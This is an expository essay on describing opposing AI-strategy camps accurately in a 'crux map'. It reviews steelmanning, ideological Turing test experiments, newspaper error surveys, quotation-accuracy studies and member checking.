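Weak men are especially hard to catch because the quotation can be accurate. Suppose the halt camp's entry quotes a prominent member word for word, "Nobody will ever solve alignment", with a date and a link, and he would confirm the quotation if the mapmaker asked him. Readers will still conclude that the camp wants a permanent halt and would see no point in a thirty-year treaty, even though most members want roughly that treaty. The mapmaker can find this error by asking the camp's members whether the entry describes their view. If one member in ten shares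 the quoted view, only about two of twenty judges chosen at random from the camp will accept the entry as their own.

Aikin and Casey write in *Straw man* (2017) that straw man fallacies misrepresent the "overall intellectual situation" in a dispute, and that people can detect them only if they know the correct representation. Many readers need a crux map because they don't already know it.

Attacking a weak view may also harm people who never held it. Slate Star Codex's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (2014) opens with an online quarrel in which Alice attacks people who frivolously diagnose themselves with autism, and Beth, who diagnosed herself after careful research, is hurt. The essay later considers whether people who often see atheists defeat creationism might come to dismiss religion altogether. If so, attacks on creationism would threaten Christians who don't believe in it. This is a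 conjecture, but a mapmaker who picks a camp's worst argument risks discrediting the whole camp.

An iron man can also misrepresent the other side. Aikin and Casey describe a pattern in which speaker A offers argument *a* for position *p*, and speaker B replaces them with the more defensible *a\** and *p\**. Anyone who has already criticized *a* now seems to have missed the point. In the tax example, the interviewer Lesley Stahl had correctly challenged what the congressman's party claimed about Reagan. After the blogger supplied a better claim, she looked as if she had her facts wrong.

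Replacing the argument a camp holds with a stronger one can also misrepresent the camp that answers it. Suppose the halt camp answers the frontier camp's worry about less careful builders by saying that a careful company that joins the race makes everyone else go faster. If the mapmaker has replaced that worry with the argument about automated alignment research, the halt camp will seem to have ignored the frontier camp's argument, even though its own entry is unchanged.

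### How audiences respond to an accurate restatement

Rapoport and Dennett expected that describing opponents fairly would help a writer's own case, though writers might worry that it makes the case less effective. Younis tested the effect in three experiments with 200 participants each, registering the hypotheses in advance (*(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, *Argumentation*, 2026). The experiments tested faithful restatement, not steelmanning.

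Participants read six dialogues about which of two charities to support. In each one, the first speaker gave two arguments for one charity, and the second speaker gave an argument for the other. Before giving that argument, the second speaker either restated the first speaker's case accurately, misrepresented it in the same number of words, or didn't restate it. Everything else stayed the same. Each participant saw all three kinds of reply, but only one version of each dialogue.

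In a preliminary test, 81 other people rated how accurately the second speaker represented the first, on a scale from 1 to 7. The faithful restatements averaged 4.88 and the misrepresentations 2.54. Participants could tell the two kinds apart, but they rated even the faithful ones less than a point above the scale's midpoint.

The first experiment measured trust, the second reasonableness and the third persuasion. The averages below are the estimated score for replies with no restatement plus the differences Younis estimated.

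| Measure, from 1 to 7 | Accurate restatement | No restatement | Misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the second speaker | 4.76 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Reasonableness of the reply | 4.82 | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| Persuasiveness | 4.29 | 4.12 | 4.15 |
| Preference for the second speaker's charity | 3.68 | 3.57 | 3.69 |

Misrepresenting the other side's case lowered trust and reasonableness by a statistically significant amount compared with restating it accurately or leaving it out. Restating it accurately did no better than leaving it out, although Younis had predicted that accurate restatement would increase trust. The versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. Younis suggests that participants judged the charities by the supporting arguments, which were identical in every version.

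The second speaker never tried to refute the arguments they restated. According to Younis, earlier research found that messages that state opposing arguments and then rebut them are more credible and persuasive than one-sided messages. A restatement followed by criticism might therefore do better than the restatements in this study. The participants were also bystanders, whereas Rapoport and Dennett were mostly concerned with the effect on the opponent. Charity is a fairly calm subject, and people may be less fair-minded about a more divisive one.

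For a mapmaker, the most important detail is that participants had just read the first speaker's own words, so they could compare these with the restatement. They marked down whoever restated them when the two didn't match. Readers of a crux map often see only the summary, so they may go on trusting a mapmaker who has misdescribed a camp. Putting a short quotation from a typical member beside each entry would let them compare the two.

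### A separate entry for the best argument

The mapmaker can still use her steelman of the halt camp if she keeps it apart from the entry that reports the camp's belief.

| Entry | Text | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| What the camp believes | Governments can agree to a halt if voters demand one | The share of sampled members who accept it, with the date |
| Best available argument | Governments can agree to a halt because each fears what its rivals might build, and inspectors could monitor the factories that make advanced chips | The mapmaker, and anyone she can name who has made the argument |

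A reader can use the camp's own entry to predict what its members will do and what might change their minds, and can use the best available argument to help decide whether they are right. Labeling the steelman as such also makes it less condescending. A commenter on the 2023 post *In favor of steelmanning* liked the phrase "fanfiction of your idea" because it removes the suggestion that the writer can state a view better than the people who hold it.

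If a map gives the strongest version of one camp's plan, it should do the same for the other camp. Otherwise it compares the best case anyone can make for one plan with whatever the other plan's supporters happened to write.

Members can help with these entries too, if the mapmaker asks them separately whether the argument is one of their reasons and whether they find it convincing. A member who answers no to the first question and yes to the second has met a new argument she likes. If many members later adopt it as a reason, the mapmaker can add it to the camp's own entry with a new date.

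The extra entry is most useful for a camp that has written little. A comment on Bensinger's post suggests that people who find the first arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to keep reading, so those who dismiss the risks may have engaged less with the arguments. Their published objections could then look weak even if they have some merit. The commenter proposes steelmanning these skeptics, or funding reasonable ones to study the arguments in depth. Funding them would cost more, but it would give the mapmaker arguments that somebody actually holds.

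## Experiments in which people state their opponents' views

Several teams have run experiments like the ideological Turing test with members of the public, on subjects from the Vietnam War to veganism. None asked about AI strategy, but their results give a first idea of how wrong a mapmaker might be about a camp she doesn't belong to. They also show how much the measured error depends on the scoring method.

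### Statements that holders accept or reject

Dawes, Singer and Lemons ran the earliest of these experiments in 1972, almost forty years before Caplan proposed his chat rooms. They recruited students who were hawks or doves on the Vietnam War and asked them to write statements that the typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that the typical dove would. A second group of hawks then accepted or rejected the hawk statements, and a second group of doves did the same with the dove statements. Each group rejected more of the statements written by its opponents than of those written by its own side, and mostly rejected the opponents' statements as too extreme. In *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* (Bet On It), Caplan quotes the counts from an account by the psychologist Clark McCauley.

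| Judges | Rejected as too extreme, written by their own side | Rejected as too extreme, written by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 11 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Doves | 8 of 40 | 9 of 40 |

Hawks rejected 40% of what doves wrote for them, but they also rejected 28% of what other hawks wrote. The first figure alone would suggest that doves had badly misread hawks. The corresponding figures for doves differ by a single statement. McCauley concluded that doves significantly exaggerated how extreme the typical hawk was, whereas hawks tended only weakly to exaggerate how extreme doves were. But the difference for hawks is just five statements in forty, and a simple comparison of these counts can't rule out chance.

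The writers described a typical hawk or dove, not themselves. A hawk could therefore exaggerate his own side's views, and the eleven rejections suggest some did. A mapmaker who asks members of a camp to write comparison entries should ask each for their own view.

Dawes and his colleagues suggested that people may exaggerate their opponents' views because moderate positions are harder to understand, which leads people to disregard signs of moderation, or because an extreme opponent is easier to dismiss. Caplan comments that a well-designed test reverses the second incentive, because describing the other side accurately makes a writer's rejection of it more credible.

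Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in a paper whose main title is also *The Ideological Turing Test*, ran a much larger experiment in the UK. They recruited 600 writers, 100 from each side of three topics: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each writer imagined chatting with someone on their own side and gave three reasons that person might offer, then did the same for the other side. This produced 1,200 arguments on each topic.

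Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, then each rated 60 arguments without knowing which side the writers were on. They rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). Each argument received ratings from ten people on each side.

The researchers asked writers what the other side might say, and asked raters whether they agreed with it. Neither group was asked to consider how good the reasons were, so the experiment tests description rather than steelmanning. It also favors common reasons over rare ones. For example, most raters who refuse vaccines might disagree with "I am scared of needles" even though it accurately describes a few of them.

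The researchers edited the arguments before the ratings began. Some writers had used the third person, and many had added sarcasm or insults. One had written that vaccine opponents were "idiots" who expected to become magnetic or have trackers in them. The researchers removed the insult and put the rest in the first person, as "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". Raters could otherwise have spotted many of the outsiders by their tone. The editing focused the experiment on the content of the arguments, but it probably made the writers look better than they would have without help, so the results may not apply to a map whose entries still contain sarcasm or insults.

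### Two ways to pass

Brand and her colleagues chose two criteria before they collected the data. Under the absolute criterion, an imitation passes if someone who really holds the view rates it 6 or 7, meaning "agree" or "strongly agree". The relative criterion accounts for how much holders agree with each other. The researchers averaged the ratings that holders gave to arguments from their own side and rounded to the nearest whole point, and an imitation passes if a holder rates it at least that high.

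The table compares each group's imitations with genuine arguments for the side it was imitating. The same holders' side rated both.

| Writers | Side they imitated | Average rating of imitations | Average rating of genuine arguments | Gap | Passed, absolute | Passed, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.46 | 4.49 | 0.03 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 5.81 | 6.00 | 0.19 | 71% | 71% |
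| Leave voters | Remain voters | 4.88 | 5.12 | 0.24 | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 4.97 | 5.23 | 0.26 | 44% | 66% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.00 | 5.57 | 0.57 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.21 | 5.96 | 0.75 | 54% | 54% |

Vegans were much worse than non-vegans at imitating the other side's arguments by the absolute criterion, but the difference disappears under the relative criterion. Non-vegans were lukewarm about all the arguments, giving an average of 4.49 to those that other non-vegans wrote against veganism and 4.55 to arguments in its favor. Since 4.49 rounds down to 4 ("neither agree nor disagree"), a vegan's imitation passed the relative criterion even if the non-vegan reading it had no opinion. Vegans gave each other's arguments an average of exactly 6, so the two criteria were the same for non-vegans imitating them.

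The two relative pass rates of 71% therefore mean different things. Vegans usually agreed with what non-vegans wrote for them, whereas non-vegans often simply did not object to what vegans wrote. The results also depend heavily on rounding. If non-vegans had rated each other's arguments 4.50 on average, the pass mark would have risen to 5, and the vegans' pass rate would have been somewhere between 32% and 71%.

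One pair of published figures doesn't fit the stated rule. The average for genuine arguments against vaccines is 5.57, which rounds to 6, so the two criteria should give vaccine supporters the same pass rate. The paper reports 49% and 54%.

A pass rate is hard to interpret on its own, because many genuine arguments will also score below a mark set near their own average. Brand and colleagues leave open whether their figures represent a surprising failure or a surprising success. The average ratings are easier to compare. Imitations scored lower than genuine arguments in all six cases, but the largest gap, 0.75 of a point, is about half the typical spread of individual ratings. People who held a position agreed with their opponents' arguments for it nearly as much as with their own side's.

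The non-vegans' ratings also illustrate why a mapmaker should show each camp both columns of the map. If she showed them only their own side's entry, their score of 4.46 might satisfy her, and she would not learn that they agreed just as much with the other side's reasons.

### Guessing who is sincere

People can recognize a statement as a view held on their own side even if they disagree with it. In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* (Experimental History), Adam Mastroianni, Jason Dana and Kris Nichols therefore asked judges to guess whether the writer was sincere, which is closer to Caplan's original idea.

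Researchers recruited 902 American Democrats and Republicans online in 2019 and asked each to write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Democrat because" or "I'm a Republican because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half the writers had to pose as members of the other party. Writers earned a bonus if most readers believed their statement. Another 746 partisans each read 16 real and fake statements from both parties and could earn up to $4 for correctly guessing which were real.

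Democratic readers did no better than chance at telling real Democrats from Republicans pretending to be Democrats, and Republican readers did no better at telling real Republicans from Democratic pretenders. When readers rated how strongly each writer identified with a party, they rated the pretenders as highly as the real partisans.

The researchers scored readers with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell real from fake from a general habit of trusting or doubting people:

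*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of real statements that a reader calls real, and *F* is the share of fake statements that she calls real. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If there are equal numbers of real and fake statements, a reader who calls 70% of each kind real gets half of them right, and her *d′* is 0.52 − 0.52 = 0. If she calls 70% of the real statements but only 50% of the fakes real, she gets 60% right, and her *d′* is 0.52 − 0 = 0.52.

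The readers' *d′* was about zero, meaning they could hardly tell real entries from imitations, and they said "real" too often. In a similar test of a map, 70% of the halt camp's members might take the mapmaker's entry for a real member's. That alone would not show that she had described the camp well, because they might accept 70% of all entries, whoever wrote them. To find out, she would have to show them entries by real members and by other outsiders as well.

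Holders also had no advantage over their opponents. Democrats were no better at judging Democratic statements than Republican ones, and the same was true of Republicans. Democrats called more of the Republican statements fake, but they did so whether or not the statements were fake. The readers were guessing whether strangers were sincere, and party members have no special authority on that, although they do on their own beliefs. The result is therefore weaker evidence against letting holders judge than it may seem.

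Yeomans (2022), in *The straw man effect*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a narrower subject, the American health care law known as ObamaCare. He asked supporters and opponents to describe the most common arguments on both sides, and rewarded them for doing well. He used language-processing software to compare each side's genuine arguments with the imitations written by its opponents. Partisans had a limited ability to describe the other side's case and to tell genuine arguments from imitations. The imitations were generally less extreme than the genuine arguments.

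Dawes and his colleagues found the opposite. A mapmaker should therefore watch for entries that are too mild as well as entries that are too strong. For example, "The halt camp wants companies to be more cautious" misstates the view of people who want every company to stop, even though it looks fair and polite.

### What software noticed

The real and fake party statements differed in ways the readers missed. Nichols tried several statistical methods on the same texts. Two common ones did no better than the readers, but a version of lasso regression was right about 70% of the time. Lasso regression predicts an outcome from many features of a text and drops the features that contribute little. In November 2024, the team added an analysis that combined it with BERT, an older language model that turns text into numbers. This was more accurate but still far from perfect.

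Real and fake statements therefore differed in some way that people missed. The difference may have nothing to do with belief. People writing about their own lives might, for instance, mention more places and relatives than people making up a life. One reader who tried an online version of the test reported recognizing a real statement because it was long and rambling and included a very specific local anecdote. Software could use such details to identify a fake statement even if it described every belief of the other side accurately.

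The team also tested whether ChatGPT could replace human readers. In May 2024, they gave 48 of the statements to the paid version, which they believed was GPT-4, with the same instructions people had received. It labeled even more of them real than people did. One statement it labeled real was a crude parody by someone posing as a transgender Democrat who loved living in Portland, Oregon.

This was a small test of one model, and newer models may do better. But a mapmaker who lacks time to find twenty members of the frontier camp will be tempted to ask a language model to play their part. If the model accepts almost every entry, its approval is little evidence that an entry is accurate. She could check for this first by giving the model entries that real members have already rejected.

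Language models can also imitate people, and judges may rate the imitations too highly. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* describes an experiment with *Question Time*, a BBC program on which politicians and other guests answer questions from an audience. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo a question and a short biography of a well-known speaker, and had it answer as that person in about 200 words. Judges rated the imitations more authentic than what the speakers had really said. No imitation can be closer to a speaker's words than the words themselves, so "authentic" must partly mean "what I would expect this person to say". An entry in a map can meet that standard by confirming the judges' assumptions about a camp.

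### Who describes opponents well

The evidence so far suggests that confident or well-informed writers are not reliably better at stating their opponents' views, so a reader probably can't judge a map by its author.

Mastroianni's team asked each writer to predict what share of readers would believe the statement. The predictions were about right on average, but the writers who expected to do well did no better than the rest. Readers' confidence didn't track their accuracy either, since they felt surer when they thought a statement was real, whether or not it was. If mapmakers are like these writers, a mapmaker's certainty that she has captured the halt camp's view is little evidence that she has.

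Strong partisans were as good at imitation as moderate ones. The researchers also asked about friends, family and home states, because they thought people who lived or mixed with the other party might do better. According to Experimental History, none of these characteristics, nor age, race, gender or education, changed performance by more than five percentage points, and most made no difference.

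Brand and her colleagues predicted that people who often read about a topic, or often discussed it with opponents, would be more likely to pass. They compared people who did so in most months or more often with everyone else, and found no sign of this benefit. On vaccines, people who often had such discussions did slightly worse. On veganism, under the absolute criterion, so did frequent readers and frequent discussers, though this may only be because vegans discuss veganism more than other people do and lukewarm non-vegans were judging the vegans' imitations.

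Yeomans found something similar with political sophistication. More sophisticated people described their own side's arguments better than less sophisticated people did, but described their opponents' arguments no better. Someone who has spent years in the frontier camp may explain its position very well, and readers of her map could easily take that as a sign that she describes the other camp well too.

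These results don't show that reading is useless. Participants reported their own habits, probably not very accurately, and the researchers don't know what they read. A vegan who watches vegan documentaries every evening is studying the topic but may learn very little about why other people eat meat. None of these experiments isolated the effect of reading a group's own arguments, as a mapmaker does when reading the halt camp's essays.

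### What arguing the other side does to the writer

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, used impersonation to test whether people who argued for a view they rejected would come to dislike its holders less.

The 203 participants were students at an American university with opinions on issues such as abortion law. Some wrote an essay, and others prepared a statement and then debated another student for 25 minutes in an anonymous online chat. Within each activity, the researchers randomly assigned students to argue either their own side or the opposite one. At least three other participants from the same session then judged who had the better argument and who was pretending. Students earned most of their bonus by being both persuasive and believable.

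Before the session, straight after it, and a few weeks later, the students rated how warmly they felt toward people who disagreed with them. The table shows the change from the first rating, in standard deviations, for students who argued the opposite side, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A positive number means they felt warmer.

| Activity | Straight after | Two to six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
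| Writing for the opposite side | 0.45 (0.10 to 0.81) | −0.15 (−0.60 to 0.30) |
| Debating for the opposite side | 0.26 (0.06 to 0.47) | 0.37 (0.12 to 0.61) |

Writing had the larger immediate effect, but only the effect of debating was still detectable weeks later. That lasting effect may come partly from taking part in a debate, whichever side a student argued. Students who debated for the opposite side had warmed by 0.21 more than those who debated for their own, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.56, so the difference could be chance. The writing group was small, with only 25 students writing for the opposite side, and it took part in a later academic year than the debaters. Many of the students also changed their opinions. Those who wrote for the opposite side moved toward it and were still closer to it weeks later.

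This warming is encouraging for anyone who wants opponents to get along, but people can feel warmer toward opponents without describing them correctly. A mapmaker might come to like the frontier camp more and still wrongly write that it thinks alignment is easy. Students whom the judges found believable didn't warm to their opponents more than the other students did. Students could also use language models to prepare, so a convincing statement didn't necessarily reflect their own understanding.

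Brand and colleagues found that people who passed their test thought better of their opponents, though the link was weak once they allowed for how agreeable the judges were. On Brexit, 41% of those who passed disagreed that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the absolute criterion disagreed that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed, but under the relative criterion the figures were 58% and 56%. The larger difference probably arises because non-vegans, who may be less inclined to call the other side immoral, passed the absolute criterion far more often than vegans.

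### Why the experiments disagree

Mastroianni and his colleagues say that both parties passed, Brand and her colleagues found high levels of mutual understanding, and Yeomans thinks false beliefs about opponents may be pervasive. Their measurements differ less than their conclusions do.

| Subject | Writer's task | Judge's task | How imitations compared with genuine statements |
|---|---|---|---|
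| Vietnam War | State what a typical hawk or dove would endorse | Accept or reject | Holders rejected somewhat more of them |
| ObamaCare | Describe the most common arguments | Tell genuine from imitation; software also compared the texts | They were less extreme, but people had trouble spotting them |
| Party loyalty | Explain in 100 words why one belongs to a party | Guess whether the writer is sincere; software did the same | People couldn't tell them apart, but software often could |
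| Veganism, vaccines, Brexit | Give three reasons someone might offer | Rate one's own agreement | Holders agreed slightly less with them |

In both experiments that used software to compare the texts, the software found differences that people had trouble noticing. Yeomans took the differences as a sign that people misunderstood their opponents, while Mastroianni's team mostly took readers' failure to notice them as a sign that people understood their opponents. In experiments that asked holders of a view whether they agreed with the statements, they agreed slightly less with imitations than with genuine statements, and the gap varied by topic.

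The tasks also differed in how many answers could succeed. Millions of people belong to each American party, for all sorts of reasons, so almost any sensible paragraph could come from a real member. Naming a group's most common arguments is harder, because the list can be wrong about the group as a whole even if every argument on it has real supporters. An entry in a crux map also describes a whole group, so in this respect the tasks that Yeomans and Dawes set are closer to mapmaking than the party statements are.

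Mastroianni suggests that Yeomans and the UK team may have reached different results because they studied different issues. He also wonders whether it matters that people only had to list arguments instead of writing a whole statement. The task can't explain much of the difference between those two experiments, since participants in both described arguments. He guesses that his own writers did well because Americans constantly hear about both parties.

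Motivation may partly explain why the experiments had different results on whether imitations are more extreme than genuine statements. Yeomans rewarded accurate imitation, and Mastroianni's team paid writers for being believed. The imitations were not more extreme than the genuine statements in either experiment. Brand and her colleagues paid a flat £1.75, and many of their writers included insults. This fits Caplan's argument that a test can reverse the temptation to exaggerate, but the comparison proves little because the experiments differ in many other ways.

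### From the public to specialists

Applying these results to AI strategy assumes that specialists behave like the public. The participants described familiar positions in a few sentences, whereas a crux map might need to explain why one group of researchers expects a particular method of aligning AI systems to fail. There are reasons to expect specialists to be either better or worse than the public at describing their opponents' views.

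A specialist may have worked with her opponents and has probably read their arguments. She can also look up what a camp has published and quote it, while the writers in the party experiment were supposed to use their own words. But her judges will be harder to satisfy. A typical Democrat may never have noticed the difference between two versions of the party's case for immigration, but a researcher who has spent ten years on one approach to alignment will notice if it is confused with another on the map. The position may also be so new that it has no standard wording for her to borrow.

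Errors are easier to find in longer accounts. Suppose someone who holds a view accepts each claim in a fellow member's account of it with probability 0.95 and each claim in an outsider's account with probability 0.9, and that the claims are independent. With one claim, the difference is five percentage points. With ten, the holder accepts every claim with probability 0.95^10, or 60%, if a member wrote the account, but only 0.9^10, or 35%, if an outsider did. A mapmaker could therefore do well in a short test and still produce a long map with many noticeable errors. Mastroianni thinks people writing as their opponents might stop being convincing if they had to produce 1,000 words, but he points out that people might also struggle to write that much convincingly about their own beliefs.

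Questioning the writers might expose even more. One reader of Experimental History objected that the party experiment wasn't really a Turing test because nobody could ask the writers anything. Anyone can write "I am a Republican", the reader argued, and writing a paragraph isn't so different. Mastroianni allows that questions might help, but he suspects that people wouldn't know what to ask, or that everyone would start to look suspicious. Specialists would at least know what to ask, such as whether the halt camp's treaty should cover systems already in use.

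An experiment that resembled mapmaking would have specialists from one camp write several pages about another, let members of the other camp question them, and ask those members which of the beliefs, if abandoned, would change their plans. Gamba and his colleagues came closest, since their debaters had to respond to each other for 25 minutes. But the judges only read the chat logs afterward, so they couldn't ask anything, and the researchers hadn't chosen them for holding the view in question. The judges in all these experiments assessed whether a statement was sincere or convincing, or whether they agreed with it, and none had to say whether it was a crux.

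## What happens when people check what was written about them

The judges in those experiments read anonymous statements about a position. In author review, people read an account of themselves, usually know who wrote it, and can ask for changes. Since the 1930s, researchers have studied how people respond to such accounts, first in newspaper articles and later in interview studies. Other researchers compare what a writer says about a text with the text itself, without consulting the people described.

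### Newspaper accuracy surveys

In 1936, Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three Minneapolis newspapers and mailed them to people they named, asking what was wrong. Of the 591 articles that came back, 46% contained at least one error, according to a table that Stray reproduces from a 2005 paper by Scott Maier. In seven later American surveys, including Maier's own, the figure ranged from 41% to 61%.

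Researchers usually divide the complaints into factual and subjective errors. Factual errors include wrong names, dates, numbers, quotations and headlines. Subjective errors are statements or omissions that mislead even though everything printed is technically correct.

In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012) repeated Maier's survey in two more countries. They sent each article to the main person the reporter had relied on as a source, with a questionnaire listing types of error. The last row of the table is a range calculated from their figures. The lower number applies if nobody who failed to reply would have found a factual error, and the upper number applies if all of them would have.

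| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles sent | 4,800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Articles returned | 3,287 (68%) | 504 (50%) | 154 (15%) |
| Returned articles with a factual error | 48.2% | 60% | 51.9% |
| Returned articles with a subjective error | 46.5% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Possible share of all articles sent with a factual error | 33% to 65% | 30% to 80% | 8% to 93% |

The Italian range is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from the survey about Italian newspapers as a whole, and the researchers call those results exploratory.

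Most of the errors were small. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), American sources rated factual errors 2.8 on average, and Swiss sources 2.5. The most common complaint in both countries was that the article left out essential information. Sources said this about 28% of American articles and 35% of Swiss ones. Subjective errors seem to damage trust more than factual errors do. In the American data, the severity of subjective errors correlated at −0.62 with how credible sources found the story, compared with −0.46 for factual errors.

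The two kinds of error are not clearly distinct, however. The survey counted misquotation as factual, and it was the most common factual error in the American articles, at 21%. But without a recording, judging whether a quotation is wrong may depend on what the reporter and the source remember.

### When the writer disputes the complaint

Few of these surveys asked the reporters, but Tillinghast (1982) did in *Newspaper Errors*. He sent nearly all the bylined local stories that two San Jose newspapers published over four weeks to the stories' main sources. The sources returned 270 stories (a 54% response rate) and claimed errors in 47% of them. Tillinghast then put the claims, except complaints about headlines, to the 47 reporters who had written the stories, and they disputed 78% of them.

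They accepted 46% of the claims about factual errors but only 5% of those about omission, misquotation and emphasis. Tillinghast counted misquotation as subjective. He concluded that much of what people call error is a difference of opinion.

That may be too generous to the reporters. Those with at least ten years in journalism accepted 33% of the claims against them, while those with less experience accepted 16%, even though experience made no difference to how many errors sources found. Some of the less experienced reporters were probably just defensive. Reporters often said that the sources were too involved in events to see them clearly.

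A companion paper, Tillinghast's *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (1982), prints some of the complaints. One article cited a fire captain as saying that bottle rockets were the major cause of fires in the metropolitan area, but he had been talking only about fires started by illegal fireworks. By dropping a qualifying phrase, the reporter greatly enlarged the claim, much as the mapmaker did when she changed the frontier camp's "one chance in ten" to "cannot".

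A judge who had struck down a city's ban on certain fireworks agreed that an article's facts and quotations were correct, but thought it made him seem indifferent to the risk of fire. The article didn't make clear that he had ruled only on the legal issues before him, and he received angry letters and calls as a result.

If someone points out a false claim, as the fire captain did, the mapmaker can correct it. The judge complained about an omission, and she shouldn't dismiss a complaint like his as a matter of taste, because he could say exactly what was missing. If members of the halt camp say she left out their main reason, she can check whether it is a crux. If it isn't, the complaint may only be about emphasis, and she can decide whether the reason deserves the space.

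She should also be careful about complaints that people make on someone else's behalf. In another San Jose story, a supporter of a school principal objected that the principal hadn't really volunteered for a transfer, because the school board had pressured him into asking for it. The principal himself read a later story with the same information and did not object to how it described his departure.

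### Silence is not assent

Maier later checked how many errors ten of the newspapers had corrected. According to Slate, about 69% of 3,600 sources returned the questionnaire, and they found 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. But the source had told the newspaper in only 130 of those cases.

Sources returned questionnaires on about 2,480 stories and found factual errors in 49% of them, but they had complained about only 5%. An editor who judged accuracy by complaints would have thought 95% of the stories were fine.

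In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier explains why people kept quiet. Many thought the error was too small to matter. Others thought a correction would do little to set the record straight, or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. Their pessimism had some basis, since the 130 complaints led to only four published corrections. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) reports that nearly all the newspapers regularly asked readers to point out mistakes, so a lack of invitations doesn't fully explain the silence.

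Maier's study assumed the sources were right about the facts. In Tillinghast's study, reporters rejected more than half of the sources' claims of error, so some of the uncorrected errors Maier counted may not have been errors. Silence still wasn't a sign of approval, because the sources who kept quiet believed the story was wrong.

The number of published corrections is just as poor a guide to accuracy. After National Public Radio adopted a vigorous corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. The increase was presumably due to the policy more than to any decline in accuracy.

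A crux map that gives an email address for corrections but lists none may therefore be full of errors. The mapmaker will learn more by sending each reviewer the relevant entries with specific questions, and following up. Maier's team got replies from 68% of sources with two reminders, while the Swiss survey got 50% with one, though the countries differed in other ways too.

She should also publish how many people she asked. Suppose she writes to twenty members of the halt camp, eight reply, and six accept the entry. She could report an endorsement rate of 75%, but the rate among all twenty could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, depending on what the other twelve think. People who dislike the idea of the map may be especially unlikely to answer. If she reports "six of the eight who replied, out of twenty asked", readers can see how many people didn't answer.

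### Checking a claim against the text it cites

Scientists often describe each other's work, and a cited paper is much easier to check than a conversation with a reporter. In quotation-accuracy studies, a reader looks up a cited paper and judges whether it supports the sentence that cites it, without asking the cited author. "Quotation" here covers any claim attributed to the paper, even a paraphrase.

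An error is major if the cited paper doesn't support the claim at all. In an early study, reviewers found a statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome that cited sources which never mentioned the condition. A minor error doesn't invalidate the main claim. In the same study's example, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the original had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% a major one. An update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and estimated that 16.9% contained an error and 8.0% a major one.

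Most of the apparent improvement in accuracy comes from a change in how the researchers counted, rather than from scientists becoming more careful. Many studies report how many references they checked, but a paper may cite the same reference several times for different claims. Studies that counted both averaged 1.56 quotations per reference. If a reviewer checks 100 references that authors have cited 156 times and finds 25 errors, there are 25 errors per 100 references, but only 16% of quotations are wrong. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated their original 28 studies by the new method, their earlier estimate fell to 17.0%. They found no sign that accuracy had improved since the 1980s.

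*Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* found a similar effect. It reported 24.1 errors per 100 references, but 14.5 per 100 quotations.

Outside readers don't always agree about what counts as an error either. Seven of the studies in the 2025 review measured agreement between two raters with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of quotations on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The average kappa was 0.73, which researchers conventionally call good. Suppose each rater marks 17% of quotations as wrong. By chance, they would agree on 0.17² + 0.83², or about 72%, so a kappa of 0.73 means that they agree on about 92%. Both would mark about 13% of the quotations as wrong, and only one would mark another 8%, so they would agree on fewer than two-thirds of the quotations that either marked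 as wrong.

A mapmaker can check a crux map in the same way. She gives someone else each entry and the passage it is based on, and asks whether the passage supports the entry. This is quick and works even if the camp refuses to cooperate. She should link to the camp's own essays rather than to an earlier map, which may have described them wrongly. Many quotation studies count it as an error when a paper cites a review article for a finding that the review took from somewhere else, partly because these second-hand claims are often wrong.

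### Interviewees who review the findings

Qualitative researchers, who often study people through long interviews, have their own version of author review. Birt, Scott and colleagues (2016) describe it in *Member checking* as returning data or results to participants, who check them for accuracy and against their own experience. In their subtitle, they ask whether the practice is a tool to enhance trustworthiness or "merely a nod to validation".

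Opinions on member checking differ widely. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* reports that it is widely regarded as one of the most powerful ways to make an interpretation trustworthy. But in *Feedback from research participants* (2017), Thomas, who taught research methods at the University of Auckland, reports little evidence that member checks improve findings. He thinks they have little relevance to research that aims at general theory, but can be useful for getting people's approval to quote them or when the researcher can't guarantee anonymity. He also considers it good practice to show draft evaluation reports to the people with a stake in them.

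Member checks may improve findings despite the lack of evidence that they do. Improvement is hard to demonstrate because a researcher needs an independent way to tell which version of the findings is better. Participants' approval of the revised version isn't independent, since they asked for the revisions.

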